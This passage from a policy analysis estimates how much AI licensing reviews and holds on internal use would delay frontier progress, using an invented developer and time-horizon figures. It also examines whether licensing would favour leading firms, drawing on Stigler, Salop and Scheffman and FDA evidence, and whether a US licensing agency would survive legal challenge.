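A rough calculation can illustrate, though not forecast, how much delay each kind of condition would cause. Suppose Tamarisk, the invented developer, takes T months to build each generation of its models, and each generation improves on the last by the same factor. The law then adds an R-month review to every generation. The delay depends mainly on what Tamarisk is allowed to do during the review.

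The calculation also needs a measure of progress. The evaluator METR uses the "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon on these tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

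### Reviews that let the next model go ahead

Under a parallel review, the public gets each model R months late, but a new one still arrives every T months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 30-day review therefore leaves the public about 0.28 doublings behind. Customers would have a model with a horizon of about 22 hours instead of 27. Ten years later they would still be 0.28 doublings behind, because the delays don't accumulate. By the same calculation, the 19 days for which customers lost access to Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 amounted to about 0.17 doublings.

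### Reviews that hold up the next model

Under a serial review, work on the next generation waits for the review to end, so each generation takes T + R months instead of T, and progress falls to T/(T + R) of its former rate. If T is 6 months and R is 2.5 months (about 75 days), the new rate is 6/8.5, or about 71 percent, of the old one. The 1.67 doublings that used to take 6 months now take 8.5, so the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to about 5.1.

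Over two years, these delays would put Tamarisk seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. The time horizon of its best model would grow 26-fold with the review, compared with about a hundredfold at the old rate.

The same review slows progress more when generations are short. A 75-day hold cuts the rate of progress to 55 percent of what it would otherwise be if a generation takes three months, but only to 83 percent if it takes twelve. Tamarisk could therefore save time by making fewer, larger jumps, which are harder to forecast and test. A cap on the size of each jump, like the one Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023, would limit how far it could do this.

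### Holds on internal use

Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, training could continue, but Tamarisk's researchers would have to use an older model for R months. Suppose the older model makes research s0 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it s times as fast. During the waiting period, the researchers do R × s0 months' worth of unaided work instead of R × s. Each waiting period therefore sets them back R(1 − s0/s) months, which is the time they need to make up the difference at speed s once they have the new model.

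If s0 is 2, s is 2.5 and R is 2.5 months, each hold adds half a month. A six-month generation then takes 6.5 months, and the doubling time rises to 3.9 months.

The value of 2 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had continued. Mowshowitz (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The value of 2.5 for the next model is a guess.

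METR's wide range matters much less than the size of the step from one model to the next, because the delay from a hold depends only on the ratio of s0 to s. If the new model makes research 25 percent faster than the old one did, the hold delays progress by a fifth of its length, whether s0 is 1.3 or 3. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 75-day hold delays progress by 1.25 months. If it makes research ten times as fast, the delay is 2.25 months, nearly as long as the delay from a serial review. The condition therefore slows progress only slightly while models improve gradually, but severely once a single model transforms research. Amodei calls the wait a "control rod" in a passage that Gould and Bostock quote.

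Using the speed-up of individual researchers for s0 and s would be a mistake, because researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a model's capability depends on the computing used to train it as well as on better methods. Cotra estimates that AI may have to make researchers' work ten times as fast to double overall progress, and reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. In Cotra's simplest version, labour and experimental computing are equally important, so the pace of finding better methods rises with the square root of the labour speed-up. If a new model raised that speed-up from 10 to 15, better methods would come about 22 percent faster, not 50 percent, and a 75-day hold would delay progress by a little under half a month.

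| Rule | Delay per six-month generation | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 3.6 months |
| Parallel 30-day review | None, but the public gets each model a month late | 3.6 months |
| 75-day hold on internal use (s0 = 2, s = 2.5) | 0.5 months | 3.9 months |
| Serial 75-day review, half of normal progress continues | 1.25 months | 4.4 months |
| Serial 75-day review, all work stops | 2.5 months | 5.1 months |

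The AI Futures Project's simulations also allow for AI that increasingly speeds up research. Lifland reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every small improvement from January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. It would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Using the project's latest simulation, Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

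These delays are longer than the waits themselves. In the simple calculation, one 60-day hold can delay progress by at most 60 days, so a delay of 126 days would require at least three holds, even if each new model was much better than the last. If each model made research only 25 percent faster, it would require more than ten. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of full recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic lost all 14 days in each generation, the total delay would be only 84 days.

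### How good is the 3.6-month figure?

The slowdown to 71 percent doesn't depend on the doubling time, but the number of doublings by which the public falls behind does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task and found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The time horizons were much less certain. The check could not rule out that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

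Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 had been much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. That gives some reason to treat doublings as comparable for recent models, whose horizons are far longer than 30 minutes.

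Progress on real work may be slower than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from the chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated length of task that AI can complete is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If the doubling time for such work were 7.2 months, a 30-day parallel review would leave the public only 0.14 doublings behind.

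### What a developer can do during a hold

The strict serial calculation assumes that Tamarisk makes no progress for 75 days. In practice, its staff could keep testing methods on small models, unless the licence forbade that too. If half of normal progress continued, each review would delay progress by 1.25 months instead of 2.5. The share is hard to know, because only a large run can show whether some methods work.

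A hold on a large run also frees the chips that Tamarisk had reserved for it. If Tamarisk used them to double its computing for experiments, it would find better methods about 40 percent faster under Cotra's square-root rule. It could also train its existing models further.

A postponed training run would start with a stock of unused improvements, known as an algorithmic overhang. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives this as a reason to delay internal use but not training. Another reason is that developers would offer fewer checkpoints (saved copies of a partly trained model) for testing if submitting one stopped them from training the next.

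Developers can easily plan around a wait if they know how long it will be. Suppose Tamarisk submits its plan for the next run two months before it finishes the current model, and officials start work at once. Only half a month of the 2.5-month review remains when Tamarisk is ready to train, so progress falls to 92 percent of its former rate rather than 71 percent. An agency that wanted the full delay would have to refuse early applications. Unexpected waits are worse for Tamarisk because it would already have reserved staff and chips. If the review took five months instead of 2.5, and Tamarisk had not applied early, the rate would fall to 55 percent.

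Developers can also plan around a wait before internal use. Under annawang's proposal, the wait for each checkpoint starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the checkpoint's weights with an auditor, and training may continue during the wait. If Tamarisk filed a checkpoint every week, its researchers would get a slightly better model every week, each delayed by the length of the wait, instead of working for months with a model from the previous generation.

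If a licence requires more safety research, the delay depends on which other uses lose chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking chips from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking them from customers does not. In a case where development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. The result depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody can measure well, but it shows that a licence condition could reduce risk without slowing progress.

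### Anthropic's six-week delay

If each day of delay to pretraining set progress back by a full day, Anthropic's voluntary delay of at least six weeks would set it back by at least 42 days. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low.

The gap exists mainly because Anthropic is delaying one training run, not its research. Customers may have to wait the full six weeks for the next Claude model, but when AI becomes dangerous depends on how much research Anthropic loses in the meantime.

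The internal-use formula gives a better estimate of that loss. For six weeks the researchers must work without a model they would otherwise have had. If that model would have made their research 25 percent faster, the delay loses them about eight days. The loss would be only two or three days if the model would have made research only about 6 percent faster, or if the freed chips and better methods made up most of the eight days, and both are plausible.

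A single delay also tends to slow progress less than a recurring one. Lifland predicts that Anthropic's 14-day wait before internal use, if applied to each new model throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. That is several times the effect of the company's longer, one-time delay to pretraining. A licence that delayed every large run would likewise slow progress more than the pretraining delay has. It might also come at a worse time for Anthropic, which chose when to start the pretraining delay.

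### How long it would take to gain a year

Amodei, quoted by Gould and Bostock, has argued that pacing could greatly reduce the risk if it added "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities. With the numbers used here, strict serial reviews would take about three and a half years to put Tamarisk one year behind. The hold on internal use would take 13 years to do the same, unless new models began to speed up research by much more than 25 percent at each step.

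Limits on research computing could achieve a year's delay sooner, because they slow every experiment from the day they take effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's computing, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example developer uses 64 percent, so the cap would leave it less than a quarter of its research computing. By Cotra's square-root rule, its methods would then improve about half as fast, and an advance that was one year away would take two. That one-year delay matches their estimate, though the rule leaves out the computing needed for the final training run.

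In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps on balance about as good as a long lag before models may do AI research, or slightly better. Political feasibility aside, they would use both, the cap for its immediate effect and the lag for the long term, when it has more effect.

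## Would licensing slow the leading developer or its rivals?

Licensing could slow either, depending on what triggers its duties. Audits, legal advice and test reports cost a small company nearly as much as a large one, so they burden small firms and newcomers most. A rule that applies when a model reaches a new level of capability stops the leader first, while the companies behind it keep working and may copy what officials have approved. Most proposals to license AI would have both effects to some degree.

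### Why an industry might want regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually obtains its own regulation, and that the rules work mainly for the industry's benefit. A subsidy would attract new firms, so established firms prefer rules that keep newcomers out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938, and the federal insurer of bank deposits, which had cut the entry of new banks by 60 percent.

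Licensing can protect established firms from rivals only if the government can control entry and those firms have more political influence than the people who would pay higher prices. Both conditions seem likely in frontier AI, where the leading companies are few and rich and need huge data centres that inspectors can find. But the protection also depends on the grounds for refusing a licence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board could turn away an airline because it thought the public did not need another one. An AI agency that could refuse only unsafe models would have less power to protect the leaders, although it could still delay newcomers.

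Stigler also noticed that politics can favour small firms. Under the 1959 oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. Exemptions for small AI developers fit this pattern.

An article in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's paper. Sam Peltzman, who estimated the effects of the 1962 drug law, defends a milder version of the theory. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his view that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition, because large firms cope better with its costs. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, for example, aimed to make banks safer but led many smaller ones to close. If Peltzman is right, a licence could protect the leading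 AI developers even if they had no part in designing it.

### Rules that cost rivals more

A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs enough. Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) works out when this happens in a market where one dominant firm sets the price and competes with many small rivals. When a rule makes each extra unit more expensive for the rivals to produce, they produce less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does.

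If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

ΔM / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × r))

where ΔM is the increase in the rivals' cost of an extra unit and s is the dominant firm's share of the market. The letter e stands for the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and r for the percentage by which rivals expand. Suppose s is 0.6, e is 1 and r is 2. The denominator is then 2.25, so a rule that adds $9 to the rivals' costs raises the price by $4. The dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than $4.

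If customers can easily switch to something the rule does not affect, e is very large and the price hardly rises. Chinese models that anyone can download give customers that option for some uses of AI, which limits what American leaders could gain from burdening American rivals.

The costs of an AI licence also differ from those in this theory. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the theory traditionally concerns variable costs, which grow with output. Testing an AI model for help with biological weapons costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost like that does not make it more expensive for a rival to serve one more customer, so it helps the leader mainly if it drives a rival out of business or discourages a newcomer from starting.

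### Small firms under the FDA

The US drug law of 1962 seems to have hurt small companies more than large ones. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA rules affected the research productivity of companies with small and large research budgets, using British trends to account for changes unrelated to the FDA. The smaller American companies suffered devastating losses in productivity. The largest had only moderate losses and apparently gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost in research.

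The result matches what Salop and Scheffman would predict, but it does not show that large companies sought the law, which Congress passed after the thalidomide scandal. The comparison also has the same weakness as the earlier British comparisons, because FDA rules affected British companies too.

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of medical device. The strictest route, which requires clinical trials, costs a company $75 million on average, and the middle route costs $24 million. After the FDA moved a type of device from the strictest route to the middle one, entry by companies with no approved devices rose tenfold compared with similar types whose rules had not changed. Entry by established device makers rose fourfold. Innovation increased most among small firms and those with the least experience of regulation,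 which suggests that knowing how to get through a review is an advantage.

Rogers found no significant rise in deaths or serious injuries from defective devices. But the FDA relaxes its rules for a type of device only after seeing how it performs in patients. The study is therefore a good argument for easing the rules on AI models that officials already understand, but a much weaker one for exempting a newcomer's frontier model.

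### The first device of its kind

Medical devices also provide the best evidence on rules that burden the leader. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) examined 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers, that companies submitted for approval between 1977 and 2007. Stern published the main results as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017). The first device of a type spent 7.2 months (34 percent) longer in review than the next one submitted after its approval. This delay equaled about 16 percent of the 3.8 years that a pioneer typically had the market to itself.

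Drugs showed the opposite pattern. Among 693 new drugs, approval took about 2 percent longer for each later place in the order of application. Stern's explanation is that drug companies know what an application must contain, while the makers of a new kind of device often have to work it out with the FDA as they go.

Two further comparisons support this. Heart devices that were the first in a new FDA category, but used technology the agency already knew, still waited about five months longer. New technology by itself added no clear delay. After the FDA published its criteria for a type of device, approvals were about 40 percent (6.1 months) faster, though this estimate is rough because only 15 of the devices came after the criteria. The FDA published its criteria for drug-coated stents only after it had approved four of them.

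The first AI model to show a new dangerous ability would probably be in the same position as those pioneers. If Tamarisk, the invented developer, built that model, it would spend months agreeing with officials on which tests to run, and its rivals could then use the same tests. An agency could reduce this disadvantage by publishing its criteria before any model reached the threshold.

Stern also found that the share of companies short of money was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. A poor company with a new idea can therefore be hurt by both the fixed cost of the review and the extra wait for going first.

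### What a licence would cost a newcomer

The training run of 10^26 operations in the first section's example used about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost $139 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Nobody knows what an AI licence would cost, but the two average costs for medical devices give a sense of scale. The table compares them with the yearly AI spending of three companies. The second and third companies spend just enough to enter the upper two tiers of the July FRONTIER Act, which are based on spending over three years.

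| Company | AI spending a year | Cost of a $24 million review | Cost of a $75 million review | Duties under the July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer with one run of 10^26 operations | $139 million | 17% | 54% | Reports on models and incidents |
| At the "large" threshold | $333 million | 7% | 23% | Also a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| At the "very large" threshold | $3.3 billion | 0.7% | 2.3% | Also a licensed evaluator |

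A review whose cost is minor for the largest companies could stop a newcomer from training its first large model. Reviewing AI could cost less than reviewing drugs, because AI tests need no patients, or more, if a developer made several models a year and each needed its own review.

The tiers in the July bill largely avoid this problem. In the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill focused on a handful of companies and spared start-ups. The bill's emergency orders would probably also apply mostly to the leading developers, because only the evaluators of very large companies would have to report an imminent danger.

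Exemptions for smaller companies also have drawbacks. A company that spent $500 million, $2 billion and $6 billion in three successive years would still be below the $10 billion threshold for the top tier, although by then it might be training models as strong as the leader's. Companies may also stay small on purpose. France imposes extra labour rules on firms with 50 or more employees, and an unusually large number of its firms are just below that size.

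### A leader three months ahead

Suppose Tamarisk is three months ahead of an invented rival, Larkspur, and both improve at the same speed. Tamarisk reaches a capability threshold on 1 January and must stop work on its next model for 75 days under a serial review like the one in the previous section. It resumes on 17 March, only 15 days before Larkspur reaches the same threshold on 1 April.

What happens to the lead then depends on how officials treat Larkspur.

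| Larkspur's treatment | Its wait | Tamarisk's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The same review | 75 days | 90 days, as before |
| A faster review, in the proportion Stern found for devices | 56 days | 71 days |
| No review | None | 15 days |
| No review, and copying saves it 30 days | None | Larkspur leads by 15 days |

If everyone has to wait equally long, the lead narrows for a while and then recovers. If Larkspur is exempt, it nearly catches up at the first threshold and is 60 days ahead after the second, even without copying. A licence could therefore slow the leader and leave the most capable model with a company that no official had examined.

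Copying is easier under some rules than others. A hold on the next training run would not stop Tamarisk from selling its current model, so Larkspur could spend the 75 days training on that model's answers. A hold on release would also delay the copying. A 75-day wait before internal use would set Tamarisk back only about half a month, by the previous section's estimate, so it would still lead even an exempt rival by about 75 days.

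Tamarisk might respond by stopping just below the threshold until Larkspur had gone through the first review, which would slow the frontier by more than 75 days. Or Tamarisk might hurry, since a 15-day lead leaves less time for safety work than a 90-day lead.

Which companies a mandatory wait would slow also depends on how the law words the trigger. In the text that Häggström quotes, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used those words and "the frontier" meant the best model in the industry, a company that stayed slightly behind would never have to wait. A fixed capability threshold would treat companies more equally, because each would have to stop when it reached the threshold.

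### Open-weight and Chinese developers

A company that publishes its models' weights could not meet licence conditions such as monitoring for misuse or withdrawing a model on request, however much it spent. A release licence with those conditions would in effect ban open-weight frontier models, even from a rich company with good security.

The ban would also affect start-ups that build products on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. They could keep using older models, or newer Chinese ones if the law allowed. An agency could limit the harm by letting developers publish any model that adds little to what people can already download, but it would have to keep track of what foreign developers had released.

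American law does not control what Chinese companies train in China. By the previous section's calculation, serial 75-day reviews would slow American progress to about 71 percent of its former rate. If Chinese developers kept their full speed, they would close a six-month American lead, which is within AISI's range for hacking, in about 20 months.

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil (train on the outputs of) and worse algorithms to steal. If half of Chinese progress comes from American work and slows in proportion, the American lead would last about 41 months. The one-half share is a guess, and the real figure might change once there was less to copy. The argument is also stronger for limits on training than for limits on release, because thieves can steal a model before it goes on sale.

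A hold on release could also cost American companies foreign sales, as RANE warned, because customers abroad may not wait for the American model.

Even 41 months may be too short for those who want the longest slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants talks with China and continued limits on chip exports. Parekh says that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei all year about China and open-source AI. Both men's companies have money at stake in that dispute.

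### Are the leading companies seeking protection?

Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for slowing it. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's later proposals for all frontier companies had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has supported regulation even when critics accused it of trying to capture the regulator. In the November essay, he adds that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are better evidence against the accusation than a company's account of itself. They put the heaviest duties on the largest companies and almost none on newcomers, and a company trying to keep newcomers out would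 want the opposite.

Still, a company can gain from a rule that binds it. If Tamarisk and Larkspur both have to wait 75 days at each threshold, Tamarisk keeps its lead and sells each generation for 8.5 months instead of six before it needs the next one. Salop and Scheffman found that when newcomers cannot enter an industry, a rule that raises every existing firm's costs equally can sometimes raise the industry's profits.

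A self-interested leader would want licensing to impose high fixed costs on every developer but set no threshold that would stop the leader first. A self-interested close follower would want such a threshold. Amodei's five principles include audits, which are mostly a fixed cost, and limits on new capabilities, which would hit Anthropic first whenever it was ahead. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. That could reflect concern about safety, a follower's interest in slowing the leader, or both.

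Draft laws are more informative than essays because they specify who has to do what. Anthropic's October draft let evaluators certify themselves, so evaluations would probably have been cheap and the draft would have done little to keep out newcomers. It also required a court order, which would have made it hard to stop the leading developer. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs would have asked for more expensive rules, so the draft looks more like an attempt by Anthropic to keep its own constraints light.

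## Could a US licensing agency survive in court and resist abuse?

A licensing agency would probably survive in court if Congress created it by statute, limited it to a few severe dangers and required it to decide promptly and give reasons. Without a statute, it would probably lose. Courts are less able to protect a company from officials who use the agency to punish it, because a lawsuit can take longer than a model stays at the frontier.

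### Is refusing a licence a prior restraint?

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it takes place, and American courts presume such orders unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) takes from that case the test that publication must be sure to cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a district judge found such a danger and stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

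Mark and Scher expect courts to judge a licence for releasing AI models by the milder test used for permit systems. To pass, such a system needs clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal.

That last requirement conflicts with the usual idea of a licence, which is that the developer (here the invented Tamarisk) must show that its model is safe. Mark and Scher want developers to demonstrate safety and the government to justify refusals, but that does not settle who wins when the evidence is unclear.

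Courts are less strict about rules that do not depend on what people say. In 2002 the Supreme Court relaxed these requirements for rally permits in Chicago's parks because officials did not consider the message, though it still required adequate standards and court review. A security standard for data centres would probably also count as neutral, but a test of whether a model explains how to grow a pathogen might not, because the examiner judges the content of the model's text.

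A rule based on content must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think a test for help with biological weapons could meet that standard. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that they were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher are less sure about loss of control, which some judges might find too speculative. The government now has better evidence than when they wrote, because AI models broke into other organisations' real systems in 2026.

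### Code, weights and outputs

The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or AI output is speech, and the answer may differ between parts of a model. Programmers write, read and discuss training code, so Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect it. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption program. The courts sided with him on source code, which people can read, but the appeals court did not extend its reasoning to the object code that only machines use. The decision does not bind other courts.

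Model weights look more like object code. Nobody chooses the individual numbers to express an idea, and Mark and Scher conclude that weights are probably not protected speech. They expect courts to protect a model's outputs, but as the user's speech rather than the model's.

In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues for much wider protection. On this view, Americans have a right to receive AI outputs whatever their source, and a developer's choices about training data and guardrails are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's. If the courts agreed, an agency that made Tamarisk remove biology papers from its training data would be interfering with Tamarisk's speech, even if no outsider ever used the model.

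Even then, the agency would have a fairly strong legal case for the conditions that slow development most. A limit on research computing, a security standard before training and a wait before internal use all regulate what a company does with its computers, so free speech is less of an obstacle to licensing training than to licensing release.

The rulings of 2026 leave most of the legal question open. In March a federal judge refused to suspend a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, because xAI, which is challenging the law, had not shown that it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection (The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, 2026). The case has gone to an appeals court (IAPP, *xAI v. Bonta*). But a final win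 for California would settle only what a state can make developers disclose, not whether a licensing agency can stop them from releasing a model.

### Does any existing law authorise licensing?

No existing statute clearly authorizes a federal agency to license frontier AI developers. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of major economic or political significance, so the Environmental Protection Agency could not use its general power over pollution to move electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI licensing is a major question. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), can write voluntary standards but cannot enforce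 them.

The Defense Production Act is a possible substitute. It lets the President direct supplies to national defence and demand information from companies, so it might support requiring them to report large training runs. Mark and Scher think it is a poor basis for blocking a release, because its purpose is to secure supplies, not to keep products off the market.

The other candidate is export control, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented because the order covered people who merely used a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog finds that the rules fit poorly. Commerce could in principle have put model weights on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created the category. Just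 Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the rules are hard to apply to outputs because they assume a known sender passes fixed information to a known recipient, while a model produces new answers for anyone who asks.

Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* predicts that courts would immediately thwart mandatory licensing that had no plausible basis in statute. That is probably true of a permanent system, but the June order lasted 18 days, and no court is known to have ruled on it. The export-control statute also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual procedure for challenging an agency. An administration that wants only a few weeks' delay may therefore not need a legal theory that would hold up in court.

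### What process is a refused applicant owed?

Constitutional due process protects a company that holds a licence better than one applying for its first. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver might be at fault. The next year, however, it held that a professor whose one-year contract had ended was not entitled to a hearing, because he had only hoped for renewal. In an emergency the government can act first and hold the hearing later, as the Court allowed in 1908 when Chicago seized spoiled food.

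A first-time applicant still has rights under ordinary administrative law. The agency must explain why it refused a license, and a court can overturn a decision that ignores the evidence or applies the criteria inconsistently. If Tamarisk had already spent $1 billion on the model, it might also claim compensation for the loss of its property.

Mark and Scher suggest licences that expire unless the agency renews them, so that the government need not justify taking one away. But under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies for renewal on time generally keeps its old licence until the agency decides. Unless Congress changed that rule, a backlogged agency would leave old licences in force long after their expiry dates.

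### Punishing a company

Two courts reached opposite results in 2026 on closely related facts. On 27 February, the administration moved to cut Anthropic off from government work after the company refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance.

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the Trump administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had failed to give it prior notice (*Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order*, 2026). Lin did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because they were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos at the same time. According to Daily Journal's *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished Anthropic over AI safety refusals* (2026), Lin concluded that they had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance".

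Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a separate exclusion under a different statute, with one of three judges dissenting. The court found ample support for the department's security concerns, because restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's political views, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond after the exclusion.

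Neither case concerned a licence, and the government has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to decide what a company may sell to others. But the rulings make it hard to predict how much courts would protect a licence applicant if officials cited national security.

If Tamarisk challenged a refusal in court, its model could also be outdated by the time it won. Lin issued a temporary order on 26 March, 27 days after the government acted, but the final ruling came after six months. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, AI time horizons double about 1.7 times in six months.

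In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Cato Institute, 2026), Londoño argues that any agency with the power to approve models would attract industry influence and political pressure. Officials could punish a company they disliked, and would be more tempted to because AI produces expressive content. Yet Londoño considers the informal system of 2026 worse in some ways than a formal one. Outsiders did not know what had made Fable 5 too dangerous or what made it safe enough to return, and Anthropic had to negotiate in private instead of appealing. Londoño wants Congress to write a law limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and checks on the regulator.

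Londoño overstates what a statute can do by saying that a formal process like the FDA's guarantees due process. Londoño also accuses the FDA of ordering extra drug reviews for political reasons. Written rules would not have prevented those reviews, though they would make it easier for a company to prove that the motive was political.

A government can do as much harm by favouring some companies as by punishing others. Just Security's article on the chokepoint state notes that the June executive order gives no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access. Large companies confident of their influence may prefer this to a law, while smaller ones have to win officials' favour. Transformer adds that, given the government's poor relations with Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether the June order was prompted by safety concerns or by hostility to the company. With published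 criteria, they could at least have checked the model against them.

### What each safeguard costs

Every limit on an agency's power to abuse a licence also limits its power to refuse a dangerous model.

| Safeguard | Abuse it makes harder | What it costs in power to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow grounds in the statute | Refusing a company for its politics | The agency cannot refuse over a danger that Congress did not list |
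| Published criteria | Secret or shifting standards | A model that meets the criteria must pass, even if officials distrust the result |
| Deadline with automatic approval | Delay as a punishment | Unfinished reviews end in approval |
| Appeal to a court | Refusals without evidence | Officials may approve doubtful models to avoid losing a case |
| Burden of proof on the government | Refusals based on vague suspicion | Unclear evidence favours release |

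The agency can reduce some of these drawbacks. It can publish the level of ability at which it would refuse a license but keep the test questions secret, so that developers cannot train for them. An emergency power could cover dangers missing from the statute. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let senior officials immediately halt development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it and presented substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. It would stay in force for a limited time while the court decided.

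This seems a better compromise than Anthropic's October draft, which would keep a dangerous model on sale until the government won in court. The compromise would still let an administration take a competitor's model off the market for three days without a judge's approval, and longer while a case was pending.

The hardest choice is who bears the burden of proof. If the government bears it, the licence works much like a recall power used before release. Congress could split the burden. The developer would have to prove that it had done the specified tests and installed the specified security, and the agency would have to justify any refusal on other grounds. The agency could then refuse an incomplete application without having to prove that the model would cause a catastrophe.

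### Expertise and the speed of rules

Most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them. Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a stronger CAISI, the agency would work with developers to create its methods for measuring automated AI research. Khan (2026), analysing the proposal in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that whoever designs such a measure largely decides what counts as dangerous, even if the statute is neutral. Khan suggests that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over them.

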